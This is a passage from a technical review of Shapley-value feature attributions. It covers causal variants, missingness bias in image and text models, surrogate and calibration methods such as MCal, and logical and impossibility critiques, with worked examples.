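Causal knowledge can also show when an explanation is accurate but easy to misread. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on whether they have it.

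Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast of 20 units, a healthy patient would have a reading of about 93, so the probability of diabetes is 99%. After 100 units, a healthy patient would be at about 125, and the probability drops below 0.1%, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. Large breakfasts therefore get negative conditional Shapley values, as if they protected against the disease. Statisticians call this collider bias, in which holding fixed a common effect of two causes, here the glucose reading, makes the causes correlated.

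Martin and Haufe avoid it by treating the kept features differently from the feature under study. They set the kept features by intervention and only observe feature j:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

They average this difference with the usual Shapley weights. If someone forces the glucose level to 130, the reading no longer contains information about diabetes. Breakfast doesn't either, so it gets an attribution of zero. In a second simulated example, conditional Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective against diabetes, while the new values made it look like a risk factor. However, the new attributions need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

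Martin and Haufe say that causal Shapley values also give large breakfasts spurious negative credit. But Y in their formula is the disease itself, whereas Heskes and colleagues explain the model's output. A good model does lower its prediction when a large breakfast accounts for the glucose. An engineer checking the software should see that effect, but a researcher looking for causes of diabetes could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

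### When the knowledge is missing or wrong

It is hard to dismiss Chen and colleagues' objection that causal knowledge is unavailable in most applications. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that building a complete graph of m features requires knowing the causal order of about m²/2 pairs, or about 200 pairs for 20 features. Biologists may know that genes affect the production of a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

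Heskes and colleagues reply that a rough order of feature groups is enough, as in the bike example. The user also has to say whether the links within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For the bike rentals, they assumed a common cause behind the two measures of the season and mutual influence among the weather features, but they admit they don't know how the weather features affect one another. A lender would face the same difficulty with income, debt and home ownership.

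Cheng and colleagues try to reduce the causal knowledge a user needs. Changing a model's input doesn't generally reveal a cause in the world. For example, raising ice-cream sales in a model can raise the predicted number of drownings, even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning. But they prove that, under three conditions, changing an input affects the average prediction only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, no feature may be an effect of the outcome, and no relevant variable may be missing. With 20 features, the user then has to judge 20 relations instead of 200. However, it is hard to ensure that no relevant variable is missing, and the result doesn't cover indirect causes.

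The graph can also be learned from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others are held fixed. The algorithm can't determine the direction of the arrow between income and home ownership, since both directions fit the lender's data equally well. Stronger assumptions can help. In simulations of 3,000 linear systems, Martin and Haufe obtained the graph with an algorithm that relies on the noise not following a bell curve.

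Mistakes in the causal graph carry over into the attributions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the limitations of its method. Michiels and colleagues measured the sensitivity of their own method by corrupting the graph of a simulated gene network and checking how well the attributions still identified the genes that drove the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, the attributions scored 97.8 with the correct graph.

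| Change to the arrows among the driving genes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most damage. False arrows did little, probably because their learned strengths were near zero. With this method, it is therefore safer to include a doubtful arrow than to omit it, provided its direction is clear. A false arrow can still change asymmetric Shapley values, as the example of the arrow with zero strength showed.

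*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the graph as an input chosen by the user and tests it by changing arrows and measuring how far the attributions move relative to their original size. In the lender example, reversing the arrow from income to ownership changes (5, 0) to (3.5, 1.5), a shift of 42% by this measure. Some shift is acceptable, since different causal assumptions should sometimes produce different explanations. But a lender that finds a 42% shift needs evidence for the direction of that arrow before it sends the explanation to an applicant.

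## Make the model able to handle gaps

The methods described so far look for better replacement values and leave the model unchanged. Other researchers think the problem is that the model was never trained to handle missing input. A classifier trained only on whole photographs processes black squares covering half an image as part of the scene, whereas a person would know to ignore them. If the classifier had been trained on images with such squares, or could skip them, the choice of replacement would matter much less.

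### A flatworm becomes a crossword puzzle

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this with 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. They divided each photograph into 196 square patches and removed more and more of them. One of their classifiers was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Such networks slide small filters across the picture and need a value for every pixel, so the researchers painted the removed patches black.

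When patches of a flatworm picture were blacked out, ResNet-50 labeled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. These are reasonable labels for a pattern of black squares. Across the whole collection, with half of each picture removed, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the replacement values.

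Two further results count against the explanation that the network simply lost the information it needed. When the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which are mostly background, the predictions still changed quickly. They also measured how close in meaning each new prediction was to the original one. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. A network still using the remaining evidence would be more likely to make a mistake close in meaning, such as confusing a flatworm with a sea slug.

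Changing the colour didn't help much. The average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel all gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred picture is still roughly recognisable.

### Measuring the shift

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

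$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs for which the model predicts class c, and q_c is the corresponding share of masked inputs. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero if the two sets are the same.

Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of complete brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". After masking, it labels 20% "tumour" and 80% "healthy". The bias is

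$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.376-0.183=0.193$$

If the masked shares had been 40% and 60%, it would have been 0.02.

The measure has two weaknesses. It compares only totals, so if half the predictions were "tumour" and half "healthy", and masking swapped them all, the bias would be zero. It can also penalise a model that handles gaps perfectly. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the explainer removes every patch. The best guess for each scan is then "healthy", so the share of "healthy" predictions rises to 100% and the bias to ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Comparing average probabilities would avoid this second problem, because a model that gives every blank scan a 60% chance of being healthy has the right average.

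### Leave the patches out

A vision transformer doesn't need a value for every pixel. It turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position, and then processes the tokens together, however many there are. Jain and colleagues therefore deleted the tokens of removed patches instead of filling in the missing pixels.

The transformer, ViT-S, often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself, since ViT-S also had much less bias than ResNet-50 when the missing patches were blacked out. Deleting the tokens worked better still.

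The researchers then explained both networks with LIME, using eight different mask colours, and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with two different colours shared top patches hardly more often than two random explanations would. For ViT-S, deleting tokens gave the same explanation every time because the method uses no mask colour, so this consistency doesn't show that the explanation is right.

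A more informative test removed the top-ranked patches and checked whether the prediction changed. Jain and colleagues tried four rankings for each network: its own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other kind of network, and a random one. Removing patches by any of the four rankings changed ResNet-50's predictions about equally fast, so black patches had about the same effect wherever they were. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest with its own ranking and next fastest with the copy's, while the other two rankings had little effect.

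Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. This greatly reduced ResNet-50's bias, and its own explanations now did better than the other three rankings. ViT-S hardly changed, so they concluded that transformers don't need retraining.

That conclusion is too general. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from everyday photographs, pictures of pets, and X-rays of bones and joints, and measured how far all the class probabilities moved from those for the full picture. Most ways of removing patches worked well when less than a quarter were missing. Beyond that, the predictions of transformers without extra training drifted increasingly far, even when the models ignored the removed patches. Transformers trained on partly masked pictures did best throughout, and for them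 it made little difference whether they ignored the patches or received zeros. Jain and colleagues mainly looked at whether the top class changed, but the top class can stay the same while its probability falls from 95% to 50%, and Shapley values would include that fall.

### Train on text with words missing

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a different argument for training with gaps. They argue that people take an explanation to show what the model learned from its data to treat as evidence, and that it doesn't show this. A common complaint is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the masked input looked strange. Hase et al. reply that for one particular trained model the cause is clear, because replacing some features changed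 the prediction.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The explainer replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word, and compares the model's outputs for the two. But the token never appeared in the training examples, so the output for it depends largely on the random numbers from which training started and on the designer's settings. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. If it gives the mask token 50%, the explainer credits the word with 45 percentage points. After training from another random start, the token might get 90% and the word only 5 points, although both models learned the same thing about "awful". They call such explanations "socially misaligned".

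Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example to each batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 percentage points on average. On text with missing words, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points.

The training also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. Without it, the best options were using the mask token or making the model ignore the word's position. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. Hase and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are unlike the training data. I doubt this explains the poor result for guessed words, since they make sentences look more natural than mask tokens do. The guesses may instead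 have added false evidence, for example by putting "wonderful" into a negative review.

Explanations often scored worse after the training. One score is the drop in the model's confidence when only the selected words remain, and a smaller drop is better. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the words selected by random search raised the ordinary model's confidence 1.5 points above its level for the full text, while the confidence of the model trained with gaps fell by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a few words that push confidence to an extreme, so the ordinary model's better score is no reason to prefer it. Removing words that count against the prediction can also legitimately raise confidence, but that should help both models.

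They admit that their training may not remove all influence of the random initialization and the designer's settings. But it does give the model some data for learning what a missing value means.

### Train a second model for incomplete inputs

An auditor usually can't retrain a bank's model but can train a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict the first one's output from any kept set. The regression network that Frye and colleagues used to estimate conditional averages is a surrogate. During training, a mask value replaces every feature outside the kept set. The mask should be a value that never occurs in the data; Frye and colleagues used −1. If the mask were 0, the surrogate couldn't distinguish a hidden income from a low one unless it also received a list of the hidden features. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that training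 with gaps differs from using a default value because the model learns to treat the mask as missing information.

For classifiers, the usual loss is the KL divergence between the class probabilities of the original model f and the surrogate g, averaged over records and kept sets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Like the squared error, this loss is smallest when g outputs the conditional v(S). An ideal surrogate for the lender's model would therefore give home ownership the same 1.5 points that conditional imputation does.

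Training with gaps gives the same answer as conditional imputation, but without drawing replacement values. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute between marginal and conditional imputation, since anyone who objects to crediting features the model doesn't use will also object to the surrogate.

Covert and colleagues show that this result holds only if the trainer chooses which features to hide independently of the record. If the trainer hid the income field mainly for poor applicants, the surrogate would learn that a hidden income is probably low. They also recommend first choosing how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones.

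That advice matters when there are many features. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) uses a surrogate to explain a medical model with 70 features. The surrogate was trained with features hidden at a rate of 50%. If each feature was hidden independently, fewer than one in 1,000 training examples kept 20 or fewer features, or 50 or more. But sets of those sizes carry more than half of the weight in the Shapley formula. The surrogate may still have produced good estimates for them, but it was trained on very few examples of them.

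Surrogates are popular because they are fast. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a network to output Shapley values directly. It uses a surrogate by default because each kept set then needs one prediction instead of an average over many background records. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same kind of surrogate.

### Correct the outputs instead

Sridhar and colleagues think that all this training is often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to its outputs. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, called a logit. For a masked input with the list of scores z, MCal computes

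$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

and converts the result into probabilities. W is a table of weights that can rescale and mix the scores, and b adds a constant to each one. With m classes, there are m² + m numbers to learn, which is 6 for two classes and 20 for four.

Suppose a masked scan gets scores of 0.85 for "healthy" and 0 for "tumour", or probabilities of 70% and 30%. If W leaves the scores unchanged and b adds 1.25 to "tumour", the probabilities become 40% and 60%.

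To learn W and b, MCal needs pairs of a complete input x and a masked version x′. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(W,b)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln P\bigl(c(x)\,\big|\,x'\bigr)\bigr]$$

where c(x) is the class that the original model predicts for the complete input, and P is that class's corrected probability for the masked one. A probability of 90% costs 0.11, and a probability of 10% costs 2.3.

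Sridhar and colleagues prove that this loss is convex, so it has no dips where training could get stuck above the lowest value. This holds because cross-entropy is a convex function of the corrected scores, those scores are weighted sums of the numbers in W and b, and a convex function of weighted sums is also convex. Training can therefore find the best correction of this form, but that correction may still be poor. For example, if the model gives a masked tumour scan and a masked healthy scan the same scores, no choice of W and b can separate them.

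The bias tends to grow as more features are masked, so MCal uses separate corrections for different amounts of masking. The researchers fitted one for each additional sixteenth of the patches removed from images, and one for each additional tenth of the features removed from text and tables. An explainer then applies the correction fitted for the share closest to the one it has masked. In their tests with different dataset sizes, fitting a correction took five seconds or less.

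*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* tested MCal on eight medical datasets. The models were a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 for exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tables. Black patches replaced the masked parts of images, a placeholder word replaced masked text, and average values replaced masked table entries. The next table gives the bias from the paper's submitted version, averaged over the different amounts of masking.

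| Data | Original model | Other replacement | Built-in handling of gaps | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
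| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

"Other replacement" means using the average colour for images and leaving words out for text. For tables, the paper describes it as using average values, which is the same as the ordinary masking, and doesn't explain why the scores differ. "Built-in handling" means that the transformer or language model ignores the removed parts, or that XGBoost uses its own rule for missing values. That rule made the bias worse on two of the three tables. Ignoring patches helped little on two image datasets and made the brain-scan result slightly worse, which is further evidence that transformers don't handle gaps well unless they are trained on them.

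MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, but it had an advantage over retraining because it used ten or sixteen corrections, while a single retrained model handled every amount of masking. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction usually does worse than retraining.

The bias score also favours MCal's method. At the minimum of MCal's loss, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the original model's predictions on the complete training inputs, because b can move each class up or down until the two match. A low bias score is therefore unsurprising, although a perfect one isn't guaranteed because the score counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities.

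There is less evidence that MCal improves explanations. On the brain scans, explanations from LIME and SHAP scored better after the correction because the model's confidence dropped less when only the top-ranked patches remained. But MCal pulls the output for a masked scan towards the prediction for the complete scan, which should reduce that drop for almost any ranking. Testing random rankings on the corrected model, as Jain and colleagues did with their retrained networks, would show whether the explanations had improved.

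Sridhar and colleagues also corrected GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on selected exam questions. For a question about a drug's side effects, the correction increased the credit given to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the problem, and reduced the credit given to "suprapubic", which only describes where the pain is. They note that medical experts still need to check whether such changes are improvements.

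MCal requires the model's raw scores, which some companies don't release. It can also overfit when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes it has to learn 1,001,000 numbers, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version that rescales each score separately and needs only 2,000. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* describes a related method, ReCalX, which also recalibrates the model's probabilities for explanations but focuses on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

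### Is it still the same model?

The most obvious objection is that an explanation of a retrained model may not apply to the one in use. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as a reason to use transformers, which can process an image with patches deleted without being retrained. That reply is weaker if transformers also need training on inputs with gaps. Sometimes users also need to know about the bias. If a hospital's scanner occasionally produces images with black areas, doctors need to know that the classifier labels such images "healthy" too often, and an explanation of a corrected model would not show this.

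Hase and colleagues avoid the objection by training the model on inputs with gaps before anyone uses it, so the model they explain is also the one that makes the decisions. This seems the best answer for a developer, since it lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

When a surrogate makes an error on some kept set of features, that error enters the attributions, and the reader can't tell it apart from the original model's behaviour. This can happen even if, as defenders of surrogates can say, the surrogate learns from the original model's outputs and is needed only when features are missing, so that the explainer can still use the original model for the complete input.

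MCal changes the model least, but switching between its corrections can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a scan has two patches and the classifier uses only the first. Its probability of "tumour" is 90% when that patch is present and 30% when it is masked. The correction for one missing patch leaves 90% unchanged and raises 30% to 40%, while the correction for two raises 30% to 50%. Once the first patch is masked, masking the second therefore raises the corrected probability from 40% to 50%.

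| Patches kept | Original output | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| First | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

The second patch never changes the original output. But after correction, adding it to an empty scan lowers the output from 50% to 40%, so its Shapley value is ½(40 − 50) + ½(90 − 90) = −5 points. A single correction for all amounts of masking would give the patch a value of zero, but MCal needed the separate corrections to compete with retraining.

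### When the evidence is gone

Another objection is that MCal always trains the model towards its prediction for the complete input. If the mask covers the whole tumour in a scan, a sensible model should become less certain, but MCal still trains the output towards "tumour". Hase and colleagues similarly remove half the words from a text but keep the full text's label.

This is partly because the correction has no information about what was under the mask. Suppose 100 masked scans have identical scores, and the model had labelled 50 of the complete scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". Training pushes the output for each scan towards certainty, but MCal must give all 100 the same output, and its loss is smallest at 50%. Surrogates end up at an average for the same reason, as does a text model trained with words missing.

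This defence only partly works for MCal, because MCal is trained to match the model's predicted class, not its probability. Suppose the model gave each of the 100 complete scans a 60% probability of "tumour". MCal treats all of them as "tumour", so its best output for the masked scans is as close to 100% as possible, which is more certain than the model was on the complete scans. A surrogate trained on the probabilities would output 60%. Using the probabilities as MCal's target too would fix this, and the loss would still be convex.

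## Do without imputed values

Better replacement values and better-trained models keep the basic procedure, which some researchers think is itself the mistake. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that every way of defining a removed feature has its own fault. They also think that even without those faults, people wouldn't learn what they want to know from the attributions.

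### A catch-22

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional imputation a catch-22, because marginal imputation runs the model on unrealistic inputs and conditional imputation requires a model of how the features vary together. Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the explainer counts as features.

In the lender example, conditional imputation gave income 3.5 points and home ownership 1.5. Suppose the application form also has a "pays no rent" column that always matches home ownership and doesn't change any applicant's score. Income now comes first in a third of the orders and raises v from 5 to 10. In the other two thirds, it follows at least one of the matching columns and raises v from 8 to 10. Its attribution is therefore ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3, and the two matching columns get 1 each. Adding the redundant column moves half a point of credit from income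 to home ownership. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if one column is a sensitive feature and the other is a copy that doesn't look sensitive.

Another of their examples shows a problem that doesn't depend on the choice of imputation. A model multiplies independent features that each average zero. With three features at 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20. If any of them is missing, the average output is 0, so v(S) is 0 for every kept set except the complete one, and each feature gets 20/3, or about 6.7. But raising the first feature from 1 to 2 would double the output to 40, while raising the third from 10 to 11 would increase it only to 22. The equal split is defensible because the average output falls to zero when any one feature is missing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which feature to change.

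Kumar and colleagues trace this to Shapley's condition about adding games together, which they consider natural only for models that add up their features. They agree that Shapley values make sense for a linear model with independent features.

### What people do with the numbers

Their other argument is about how people use explanations. Social science research suggests that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. Shapley attributions usually contrast the output with an average, which may not match the output for any real case. Naming a fixed reference, as Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, partly addresses this objection.

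Even without imputed values, an attribution doesn't show how to change a feature to get a higher output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. But 2 is the maximum, so any change to x would lower the output, even though the positive attribution might suggest that raising x would increase it.

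Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of people at work. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another, managers at a company judged a model useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuition. A third found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These studies are good evidence that people over-trust attributions, but weaker evidence against Shapley values in particular, and Kumar and colleagues say many of their criticisms apply to other explanation methods too.

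### The switch and the three sensors

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical critique, based on logic, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their real values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features destroys the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

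One of their functions has four yes-or-no features and works like an alarm with a power switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) only if the switch is on and exactly two sensors read 1. In the case being explained, the switch is on, all three sensors read 1, and the alarm is silent (output 0). The three sensor readings guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, and no other minimal set of features does, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

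To calculate Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional imputation give the same result. The table shows v(S), which here is the probability that the alarm sounds.

| Sensors kept | Switch removed | Switch kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
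| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or 3 sensors, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four attributions must sum to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each sensor. The irrelevant switch has the largest attribution in absolute terms.

Reading SHAP values with their signs can avoid the errors of ranking them by size, but not in every case. In the alarm example, the sensors have negative values because they made the alarm less likely to sound, and the switch has a positive value because it made the alarm more likely. Read this way, the explanation is accurate. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model where signs don't help. It has two yes-or-no features, and its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and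 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, while x₂ gets 0.25. Adding x₁ first raises the average output, and adding it second lowers the average by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. Later work extended the criticism to continuous models. These results don't show how often the problem arises in models people actually train.

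### A value function without averages

The result depends on the value function. If the alarm's baseline is the current state except that one sensor reads 0, that sensor gets −1 and the switch gets 0. With an all-zero baseline, the switch gets 0.25 and each sensor gets about −0.08, so naming a baseline doesn't always help.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) therefore blame only the value function and keep Shapley's formula. One of their replacement value functions sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the alarm, v(S) is 1 only when S contains all three sensors, so each sensor gets ⅓ and the switch gets 0. Under this definition, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

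The new scores have no sign, so they can't show that the switch and the sensors affect the prediction in opposite directions. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Although nothing is averaged, the guarantee still has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones.

For complex models, nuSHAP, the program that computes these scores, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which can be the training data. Using the training data removes the impossible inputs, but as with exact matching, all features get equal credit when an applicant's values are unique.

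Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The average score ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower dataset. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris result, though some overlap is inevitable there because the dataset has only four features. The test shows that the two definitions differ in practice, but not which one is better.

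The critique has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's paper in 2023, and they invite readers to consult the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a companion paper, Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists two likely objections: that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and that counterexamples should come from practical classifiers. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its record, including its use in published discoveries and more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is right, but the discoveries would still be some evidence in SHAP's favour if researchers had confirmed them by other means.

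### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution shows how a model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a score depends only on income. An applicant earning $50,000 scores 60, and around that income each extra $1,000 adds a point. If the average score in the background data is also 60, income gets an attribution of 0, even though a small raise would increase the score. If the developer then changes the model only for incomes above $100,000 and the average score drops to 40, the applicant's attribution rises to 20, but a small raise has the same effect as before.

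The theorem generalises this. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline or background data.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties. When features are correlated, conditional SHAP lacks the second, as the lender's 1.5 points for home ownership show, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

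There are also conditions on the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The model class must be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

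Under these conditions, any model behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution value for the feature. A user who tries to infer that behaviour from the attribution alone therefore can't guarantee a better balance of correct detections and false alarms than random guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They considered changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, which measure the slope at the input, and LIME did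 much better on some tables, but no method did well on images.

People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, though its defenders can fairly say that it explains the difference from an average and was never meant for this. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

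They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model reacts to a watermark of ten pixels, detecting a reaction more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The method still puts invented values into the model, but they stay close to the real ones.

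### Average over similar real people

Cohort Shapley never runs the model on an invented input. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) keep Shapley's formula but define v(S) as the average prediction for all real records that resemble the case on every feature in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the average over all records. Each added feature narrows the group, or cohort, and gets credit for the resulting change in the average.

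If "resemble" means "have exactly the same value", cohort Shapley is conditional imputation by exact matching, and the lender's applicant again gets 3.5 and 1.5. For continuous features, Mase and colleagues accept near matches. Cohort Shapley uses every record unchanged, whereas conditional imputation would combine the applicant's kept values with another person's remaining ones.

Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with a mean baseline on data about 506 areas of Boston, using a model that predicts house prices from 13 features. For one area, the model predicted a price of 28.38, against 13.43 for the average record. The mean baseline made crime the most important feature, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. They attribute the difference to an artificial input whose combination of crime rate and zoning was unlike anything in the data. The model predicted 14.17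 for that input, close to its prediction for the average record, and they consider that prediction unreliable.

Cohort Shapley also gave a large share of credit to ZN, the proportion of land zoned for large plots, which the model hardly used, if at all. The mean baseline gave it zero. Areas with a high ZN tend to have a smaller share of residents of low social status, a feature the model uses, so narrowing the cohort to such areas raises the average predicted price. Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should get such credit, but Mase and colleagues regard it as an advantage for detecting indirect discrimination. They add that a large value for a protected feature doesn't prove discrimination and should be investigated further.

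Cohort Shapley needs only a model's past predictions, not access to the model. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that, of the methods it compares, only cohort Shapley works on the COMPAS data, which contain a proprietary program's predictions about criminal defendants but not the program. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) uses the method to measure the impact of race on those predictions.

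But the user has to define similarity. Suppose four applicants aged 30, 34, 41 and 60 have scores of 10, 8, 2 and 0, which average 5. For the 30-year-old, the average rises to 9 if people within five years count as similar, but only to 6.7 if people within fifteen years do. Age therefore adds 4 points under the first rule and 1.7 under the second. Narrow rules also make the averages noisy. Mase and colleagues concede that their method doesn't escape the catch-22, because a similarity rule is also an assumption about how the features are distributed.

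### Use a model with readable parts

A developer who is free to choose the model can avoid the problem by building one that needs no separate explanation. An additive model calculates its output as

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$$

where c is a constant and each g is a curve that depends on one feature. A user can plot the curves and read off what each value contributes, without removing anything.

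The curves also give the marginal Shapley values directly. As in a linear model, a feature's attribution is its own contribution minus its average contribution:

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

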